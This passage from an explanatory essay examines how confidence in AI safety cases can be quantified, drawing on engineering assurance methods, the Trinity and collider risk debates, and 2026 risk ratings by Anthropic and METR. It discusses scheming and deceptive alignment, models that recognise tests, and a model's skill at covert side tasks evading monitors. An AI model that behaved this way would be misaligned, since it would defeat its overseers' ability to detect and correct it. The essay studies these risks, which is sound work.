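| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh component, with a probability of 80%, is the side-claim that the three stages follow one another without delay. There are two ways to combine the seven. The product rule multiplies them:

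confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where each doubt d is 1 − p:

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇).

The product is 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the second rule gives a lower bound of zero. This bound holds however the components depend on one another. The product rule needs independent components or, as in Carlsmith's chain, probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the later sub-claims are already conditional, since they describe what happens once someone has detected an attack. Multiplying the probabilities of the three sub-claims is therefore exact.

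Neither result is the probability that the developer will be safe, because a top claim can be true even if part of the argument for it is false. In the coding example, the monitor might not work, but the model might never attempt sabotage.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how strong the components would have to be for 95% confidence overall. If all seven are equally strong, the product rule requires 0.95^(1/7) = 99.27% for each, and the sum of doubts requires 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.29%. Both round to 99.3%. To reduce the overall doubt to one in a million, the doubt about each component would have to be

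0.000001 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1.4 in ten million.

Many of these components are judgements, such as whether a drill shows what managers would do in a real emergency. By the 3/n rule, an assessor could support a claim to be right 99.3% of the time with a record of about 420 similar judgements and no mistakes. For a doubt of 1.4 in ten million, the assessor would need about 21 million judgements with no mistakes. A complete safety case also has many more than seven components.

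| Components, all necessary | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Doubt allowed in each for one-in-a-million doubt overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 1 in 7 million |
| 100 | 99.95% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1 in a billion |

Barrett and colleagues expected even 99.3% confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for cyber misuse, although security companies have long records of attacks, including how long some went undetected. A misalignment case would need the same confidence in its components, with much less evidence.

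The rules also penalise thoroughness. If an engineer notices an unstated assumption and adds it to the case with 99% confidence, the calculated confidence falls, although the case has improved. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to allow for this, but the adjustment is another subjective number.

### Fifty copies of one language model

Barrett and colleagues did not have time to ask human experts for the leaves' probabilities, so they ran the Delphi method with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The copies revised their answers for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less.

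They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters. They then asked it about eight defeaters from the cyber misuse case. It assigned probabilities between 62% and 73% to seven of them, including the possibility that developers would be reluctant to shut a model down. It assigned 19% to the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning.

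If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none is correct would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

They see reproducibility as one advantage of the panel. Over ten runs, the 19% estimate had a standard deviation of only 5 points. But that measures how much the runs vary, not how close the estimate is to the truth. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), observe in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that a method that always reports medium confidence is repeatable even though it doesn't measure anything.

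Reproducibility makes a developer easier to check, because a regulator could rerun the panel to see whether the developer had picked a convenient answer, or remove a piece of evidence from the prompt to see how much it mattered. The Metaculus results are some evidence of accuracy on ordinary events, but 100 questions are too few to test a claim of 99.3%. A newer model might forecast better, but assessors still couldn't check its answers about scheming, because nobody has a set of past safety cases in which it later became clear whether the model was scheming.

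### Implausible results and the replies

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found cases in which nine of them gave implausible results. In one example, an assessor was 85% confident that engineers had identified all the hazards, and the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, which means the engineers had almost certainly missed a hazard, the method still gave 86.4% confidence.

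Another method combined evidence about 21 hazards into a degree of belief that engineers had dealt with all of them. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that it was still present, the degree of belief fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then counted 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, it fell to 0.08.

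They also found little evidence that any of the methods works. For most of the proposals, the only evidence was an example with a plausible answer. The exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the extreme examples cannot arise in Assurance 2.0. An assessor who thought a list of hazards had a 0.1% chance of being complete would reject the case before calculating anything. Their formula would also give a sensible answer of less than 0.1%, because it multiplies the result by confidence in the list.

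This answers the examples but not the complaint about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples that give plausible answers, which is the kind of support Graydon and Holloway found inadequate. Graydon and Holloway propose stricter tests. Different assessors should get similar numbers from the same argument, and different acceptable arguments about the same system should give similar numbers. Systems with higher calculated confidence should also have fewer accidents, but nobody can run that test for catastrophic misalignment.

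Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because both give very low confidence in large arguments almost regardless of their structure. They now choose a rule for each step, such as a weighted average when the sub-claims cover separate situations. In their example, three situations account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system handles them, so the weighted average is 90.5%.

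Using the average is correct if only one of the three situations will arise. But a widely used AI model could meet all three, and the probability that it handles all of them cannot exceed the 80% assigned to the weakest sub-claim, so a developer who used the average would be overconfident.

Assurance 2.0 treats the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. Slides from the security consultancy NCC Group (2024) similarly describe the purpose as exploring assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". In Barrett and colleagues' illustrative numbers, refuting the concern that attacks can go undetected for weeks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the concern about commercial pressure to keep the model online would raise it only to 20%. This ranking can be useful even if none of the percentages is accurate.

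### Two arguments for the same claim

A developer can also give two separate arguments for one claim, either of which would be enough. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If the legs are independent, the claim is in doubt only when both fail, so the doubts multiply:

doubt about the claim = doubt about one leg × doubt about the other.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover code that should never run). Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

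They then multiply by the assessor's confidence that the two legs really are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The calculation treats the whole argument as worthless if the legs turn out not to be independent. But testing would still support the claim. If the analysis adds nothing in that case, the confidence is

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

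For misalignment, the legs might be a control argument and a trustworthiness argument, each with 90% confidence. If they are independent, the combined confidence is 99%. But suppose both rely on tests, and part of the doubt about each is that the model may recognise those tests. If it does, both legs fail. The table shows the effect on the combined confidence when the rest of the doubt is independent.

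| Part of each leg's 10% doubt that both legs share | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 percentage point | 98.2% |
| 5 percentage points | 94.7% |
| All 10 percentage points | 90% |

Adding more legs to the argument cannot reduce the overall doubt below the doubt about the assumptions they all share, just as adding channels to an aircraft system cannot make it more reliable than the power supply they all use. To bring the overall doubt below one in a million, the developer would have to have less than a one-in-a-million doubt about each shared assumption.

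A second leg of the argument helps most when its evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. Another million tests that the model can recognise as tests add little. Running the model on a machine with no network connection is more useful, because whether the machine has a connection does not depend on how the model behaves in tests.

### A safety case for deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not have a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards. The system could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developer's goals while hiding different ones. For each hazard, the case includes an argument that the developer has controlled the risk during development, at deployment and afterwards.

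They chose this structure because they think existing AI safety cases rely too heavily on final tests finding nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash when tested.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained a model to reason about written safety rules. This reduced its rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The table lists this result with other claims that a case against deceptive alignment would need, and the best available support for putting a number on them.

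| Claim | Support for a number |
|---|---|
| Training reduced scheming to under 1% in the tests | The test results, which give a rate and a margin of error |
| Monitoring catches attempts to scheme | Staged attempts, but only for attempts of the kinds staged |
| Staff stop the model in time | Timed drills and past incidents, which may not show what managers do when a shutdown is expensive |
| The model schemes as rarely in real use as in tests | Small experiments on common misbehaviour, which may not apply to scheming |
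| The list of hazards is complete | None |

The first number is defensible, but it only measures a frequency in a set of tests. At a rate of 1%, a million similar situations would produce 10,000 instances of scheming, so the safety case would still depend heavily on other safeguards. Drills and staged attempts can also produce defensible numbers for the conditions they cover. Whether the hazard list is complete is a matter of judgement, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazards a frontier AI safety case should include.

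An assessor could be 99.9% sure that the tests measured a rate below 1% and only 60% sure that the rate would stay that low in real use. If the argument needs both claims, the assessor can be at most 60% confident in it, and measuring the test rate more precisely would not raise that limit.

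## How doubt about the argument limits the risk that can be claimed

Suppose a safety case concludes that a model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and an assessor is 99.9% confident in the argument. The 0.1% of doubt may matter much more than the one-in-a-billion estimate, because the risk could be almost anything if the argument is wrong.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

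Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that includes this doubt. An argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of disaster is the sum of its probabilities in the two cases:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, given sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, given flawed) × P(flawed).

A report that calculates a risk of one in a billion supplies only P(disaster, given sound), since its authors can't allow for mistakes they haven't noticed. If the assessor thinks a flawed argument would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is

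10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The total risk of 10⁻⁵ is 10,000 times the calculated risk of 10⁻⁹. Refining the calculation until it gave 10⁻¹² would leave the total at 10⁻⁵. The table shows the total for an argument that puts the risk at 10⁻⁹.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if a flaw makes disaster certain | Total if a flaw leaves a 1% risk | Total if a flaw leaves a 0.1% risk |
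|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The correction matters mainly for very small risks. If Carlsmith's 5% estimate had a 10% chance of resting on a flawed argument, the total risk would be between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on how high the risk is if the argument is flawed. With the same chance of a flaw, a claimed risk of one in a billion could rise to about 10%, an increase by a factor of 100 million.

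Even without statistics on AI catastrophes, people can count how often arguments turn out to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. From such figures, Ord and colleagues suggest that about one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. Biomedical papers and hospital doses are a questionable reference class for AI safety cases, but it would be hard to defend a flaw rate thousands of times lower for arguments in a much younger field.

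The paper also separates three places where a flaw can be. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a slip. The chance that the argument is sound is then

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Rechecking the arithmetic improves only the probability that the calculation is correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, and recalculating would not have revealed this.

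Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own work. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶. The average is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the calculated risk.

### Assuming the worst

The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate. An assessor who can't defend any figure for it can assume that disaster is certain in that case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derived the resulting bound after experience with the Sizewell B reactor. Some people involved in licensing the reactor seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat one in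 1,000 as the true failure rate.

Suppose that an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y, and will say nothing more. Many distributions of belief fit this statement. The probability that the next demand fails is the average of the distribution, so the worst distribution puts all the belief as high as the statement allows. A share of 1 − x goes at y, and a share of x goes at 1, where failure is certain. The average is

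y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy.

Suppose an expert claims that a risk is no greater than y, and the probability that the claim is false is x. In the worst case, where the risk is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, the formula of Ord and colleagues gives a total risk of x + y − xy. This can't be smaller than x, so the expert can't justify a figure below x. To justify a figure of one in 1,000 from a claim of one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. To justify a figure of 10⁻⁶, the expert needs a doubt below 10⁻⁶, however small y is. An AI safety case held with 95% confidence supports only a bound of about 5% in the worst case, even if the risk it claims is much smaller.

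Ord and colleagues' formula uses doubt about whether the argument is sound, while Bishop and colleagues' formula uses doubt about whether the claim is true. Doubt about the claim should be smaller, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

A developer can also report the risk bound and the confidence in it separately, saying that the risk is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. This is a legitimate tolerance claim. But a government deciding whether to expose people to the model needs the overall probability of a catastrophe, which has to account for the 5% chance that the bound is wrong.

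### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists have twice had to judge the risk of a global catastrophe that had never happened. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Edward Teller worried that the bomb's heat might start runaway fusion in the air. Horgan recounts in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

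They could compare the energy that fusing nuclei would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists concluded that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. The scientists gave no probability. They acknowledged that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than their analysis assumed, and called for further work.

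A probability appeared later, in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

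Compton's figure of three in a million has no basis as an estimate of how nitrogen behaves. Read as an allowance for the physicists' mistakes, it would imply that they were fairly confident in their work. If their analysis showed that ignition was impossible, the whole risk came from the chance that the analysis was wrong. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, multiplied by a three in 1,000 chance of ignition if there was one, gives three in a million. Nothing suggests that Compton calculated it this way.

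PC Gamer reported that the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies in 2025 to calculate a "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines this as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control.

In 1954 the bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues describe this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the theory but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

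### Collider safety reviews

The second case began in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that the collider could cause a strange-matter disaster only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps carried a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Theory counted against all four conditions. The Moon's survival was also evidence against such a disaster, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

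From such evidence, Jaffe and colleagues derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life. The bounds ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions. A second group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to derive a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Kent's first objection is that these bounds are not small for an event that would kill everyone. With a population of six billion, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths, and 10⁻⁵ means 60,000. He doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British policy on nuclear waste limited the risk of killing around five people to one in a million per year. Scaling this standard up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

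He also found elementary mistakes in how the physicists described their results. The second group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but its own bound allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Jaffe and colleagues originally wrote in their review that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but by then the US government had authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the original version.

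This does not mean that the true risk is high. Kent stresses that the figures are upper bounds, and that the risk is zero if current theory is right. He questions what the bounds could support without that theory. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when trying to rule out a global catastrophe.

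The second group's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one error in the argument. Even if the chance of disaster given an error were only one in a million, this would add 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the probability of disaster, more than the group's bound for a single year.

Reviewers later found a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. If collisions often destroyed planets, only people on planets that happened to survive could look back at the record, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected for this, and their bound on the risk was still below 10⁻¹² per year. The same effect weakens any argument that AI must be safe because it hasn't yet killed everyone.

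A larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, raised the question again in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes. By the 3/n rule, this can only limit the risk to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per programme, or about 200,000 expected deaths. Cosmic rays hitting stars across the visible universe had produced the equivalent of about 10³¹ programmes, which would support a bound of 3 × 10⁻³¹ if astronomers could have noticed every disaster.

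The LHC review gives no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of its authors, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If the argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰. Both colliders have since run for years without a disaster, but we would expect that whether the risk was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

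### What the physicists had

The physicists had no base rate for the catastrophe, but they had theories that thousands of unrelated experiments had tested. They could predict how nitrogen nuclei would behave at a given temperature because nuclei behave the same way in a laboratory, a bomb and a star. No comparable theory predicts what goals a neural network will acquire from training, or how it will act in situations unlike those it was trained on. Of the three kinds of flaw, AI developers can check for errors in their calculations, but they have little basis for estimating how likely the theory is to be adequate.

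Estimates of AI risk also lack natural experiments. Cosmic rays had been producing collisions like those in a collider for billions of years, often at higher energies, so people deciding whether to build one could use that evidence without taking the risk themselves. There is no comparable record of earlier civilisations that built powerful AI. Weaker models provide some evidence, but they differ from their successors in the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible.

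Even the natural collisions did not match the collider's perfectly. Cosmic rays strike a body at rest, so what they create tends to keep moving at high speed. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their products nearly still, which makes them easier for the Earth to capture. Ellis and colleagues could use known physics to work out whether this difference mattered. An AI developer has no such way to determine how much a test differs from real use, especially if the model can distinguish the two.

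### When a flawed argument still leaves little risk

One reply is that disaster may be very unlikely even if the argument for safety fails, as Jaffe and colleagues argued about RHIC. A critic could dismiss the evidence from the Moon by assuming that strangelets form only when gold nuclei collide, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest. But those assumptions give no reason to think dangerous strangelets are more likely.

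Ord and colleagues were less reassured about the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

The formula does not forbid every action, even though no safety argument is certain. Ord and colleagues argue that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. By contrast, researchers have described several ways in which powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities that people have claimed for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny".

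How much the reply helps an AI developer depends on the model. If a chatbot has no tools and little skill at anything dangerous, a mistake in its safety case probably leaves a very small risk. For a stronger model, the developer might use a figure from expert elicitation, such as the median estimate of 0.3% for a catastrophe caused by any AI by 2030. If the risk given a flaw were 0.3%, the developer could claim an overall risk of one in a million when the probability of a flaw was about one in 3,000, rather than one in a million. That standard is easier to meet but still very demanding, and the 0.3% is itself a judgement.

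A record of failure-free use can also reduce the risk given a flaw, because a system certain to fail would already have failed. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case bound is about 0.0105 before any testing, but falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure, close to the expert's figure of 0.0005.

For a catastrophe, each year of deployment might count as one trial. An assessor who is 90% confident that the yearly risk is negligible starts with a worst-case bound of 10% on that risk. One year without a catastrophe lowers the bound to about 2.6%, and ten such years lower it to about 0.4%, provided that the model and its uses don't change. Tests can supply trials faster, but only if they represent real use.

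### Several arguments at once

A second argument can cover the case in which the first one fails. The LHC review does this for black holes. It first argues that any microscopic black hole should evaporate at once. If some did not, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of those made by cosmic rays and been damaged by them. If they were somehow neutral as well, dense stars would still have captured them and would not have lasted as long as they have.

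If such arguments are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is the product of the doubts about each, as in a multi-legged safety case. Having several is useful because one may fail. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek had given theoretical reasons why existing accelerators could not make black holes, and that advances in string theory later undermined them. The arguments from evaporation and from the survival of stars did not depend on his reasons.

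Kent warns against too readily multiplying together the probabilities that each argument is wrong. The bounds from the Moon and stars use theory to predict how strangelets would move and decay, so an error in the theory could invalidate both the theoretical argument and the evidence meant to support it.

AI alignment techniques appear to overlap much more in the conditions that might make them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compared seven techniques against seven such conditions.

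Three of the cheapest techniques to adopt are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI model, and training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions threaten all three:

- The model's capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
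- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is a proposal for an AI system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and its developers would probably have to accept much lower performance. Dung and Mai classified the techniques by reasoning about them, without measuring how often any two fail together, and they call the analysis exploratory. It still gives a developer good reason not to multiply its doubts about each technique together, as if the techniques failed independently.

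### Evidence that a fault is absent

As in the self-driving car example, failure-free use can't bring the worst-case bound below the figure originally claimed. An expert who is initially 90% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses still has a bound of about one in a million after a billion uses without failure.

Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. If the expert is instead 90% confident that the system can never fail, the bound after the same billion uses is about four in 100 billion, and it keeps falling with further failure-free use. They think experts would find this belief easier to justify than a precise belief about a tiny failure rate. An engineer can argue that a program is so simple that its designers could have got it completely right, but has much less basis for saying that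 a complicated program's faults cause a failure only once in a billion uses.

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, holds that sufficiently simple software can be perfect, but that we can never be certain it is. Even a mathematical proof leaves doubt, because the proof-checking software may be faulty or the formal specification may not match what the designers meant.

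A trained model might likewise have no dangerous goal at all, and an assessor who thought this very likely could support a strong claim. But in software, such confidence comes from having a simple design and a specification to check it against. A network with billions of learned weights has no simple design, and nobody has formally specified what it means for a model not to be misaligned. Developers could make a better case that a simple device, such as a switch that cuts the power to a data centre, has no faults.

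## How developers and regulators state misalignment risk without a demonstrated probability

AI developers keep releasing models even though they cannot argue that a trained model is free of dangerous faults the way an engineer can for a power switch. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers who cannot show that a system meets a numerical target can deploy it with limited confidence, hold it back, or weaken the target. AI developers have mostly avoided this choice by setting no numerical target for misalignment. Instead, they describe the risk in words or set limits on something they can measure. But a company that releases a model still accepts some probability of catastrophe, and one can sometimes work out roughly what probability its decision implies.

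### Severity without probability

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

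xAI came closest to giving a number. Its threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This specifies how bad an event must be, but not how likely it may be. A company that put the chance of such an event at 30% could adopt the same threshold as one that put it at one in a billion. OpenAI similarly defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without giving an acceptable probability.

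Misalignment got even less attention than misuse. xAI did not set a tolerance level for loss of control. Google DeepMind left misalignment out of its criteria for accepting risk, saying its thresholds for misalignment were still exploratory.

OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its policy that if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, and it might lower its requirements. But several developers could each truthfully call their own contribution small while the total risk was large. If ten companies each added an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be nearly 10%.

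The scores measure the companies' written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy requires. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute over the new version in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company cannot provide enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which sum up the risk of misalignment in a word or two.

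### What "low" could mean

The table shows how Anthropic rated misalignment risk during 2026.

| Month | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
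| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Mythos 5 appears in the table twice, with different ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Changing a rating on new evidence is reasonable, but without numbers nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimate rose by half or by a factor of a hundred. The June rating had a smaller version of the same problem. The summary of the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, called the risk "low" while the body called it "very low", and Anthropic (2026) had to correct the summary.

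The rating reflects both probability and severity. In its August report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, is low. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and a one in 100 million chance of killing a billion both have an expected toll of ten deaths, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

To support the rating, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the company considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether the company would stop the harm in time. This is a chain of steps like Carlsmith's, but Anthropic assesses the steps in words instead of percentages.

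Other organisations have attached numbers to such words. The table compares the scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |

Anthropic calls severe, unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely", and thinks it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate any resulting catastrophic harm. If "somewhat likely" is as strong as "likely", then on the intelligence agencies' scale the misalignment has a probability of 5–20% and mitigation fails 20–45% of the time, so the chance of both is between 1% and 9%. On the IPCC's scale it is between zero and about 3%. Not every such failure would end in catastrophe, and Anthropic may have meant much smaller numbers. But a reader who takes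 the words in their official senses can't rule out a risk of several per cent.

Much of the argument also depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If they were good at it, the absence of observed sabotage would be weak evidence that none had occurred. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but the rating stayed at "low".

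Anthropic often rates a new model's risk by comparing it with an earlier model. It rated Opus 5's risk "very low" because it had given Fable 5 that rating and had found no new concerning properties. The comparison saves work, but small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed. If each new model were 50% riskier than the last and Anthropic could not detect the difference, the sixth successor would be about 11 times as risky as the original and would have the same rating.

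For Mythos 5.2, the evidence included the sandbox tests, in which the model broke the rules about as rarely as Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise and then decides whether they have risen enough to matter. He thinks most of these decisions have been good, but objects that nobody knows in advance which result would have led to a different one.

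### Who checks the word

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the main outside reviewer of Anthropic's ratings. Its review of the Opus 4.6 assessment (METR, 2026) agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. By the 3/n rule, even ten such weeks would only show that major incidents happen less often than about once every three weeks.

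In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work on the August report "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

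METR later had much more access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

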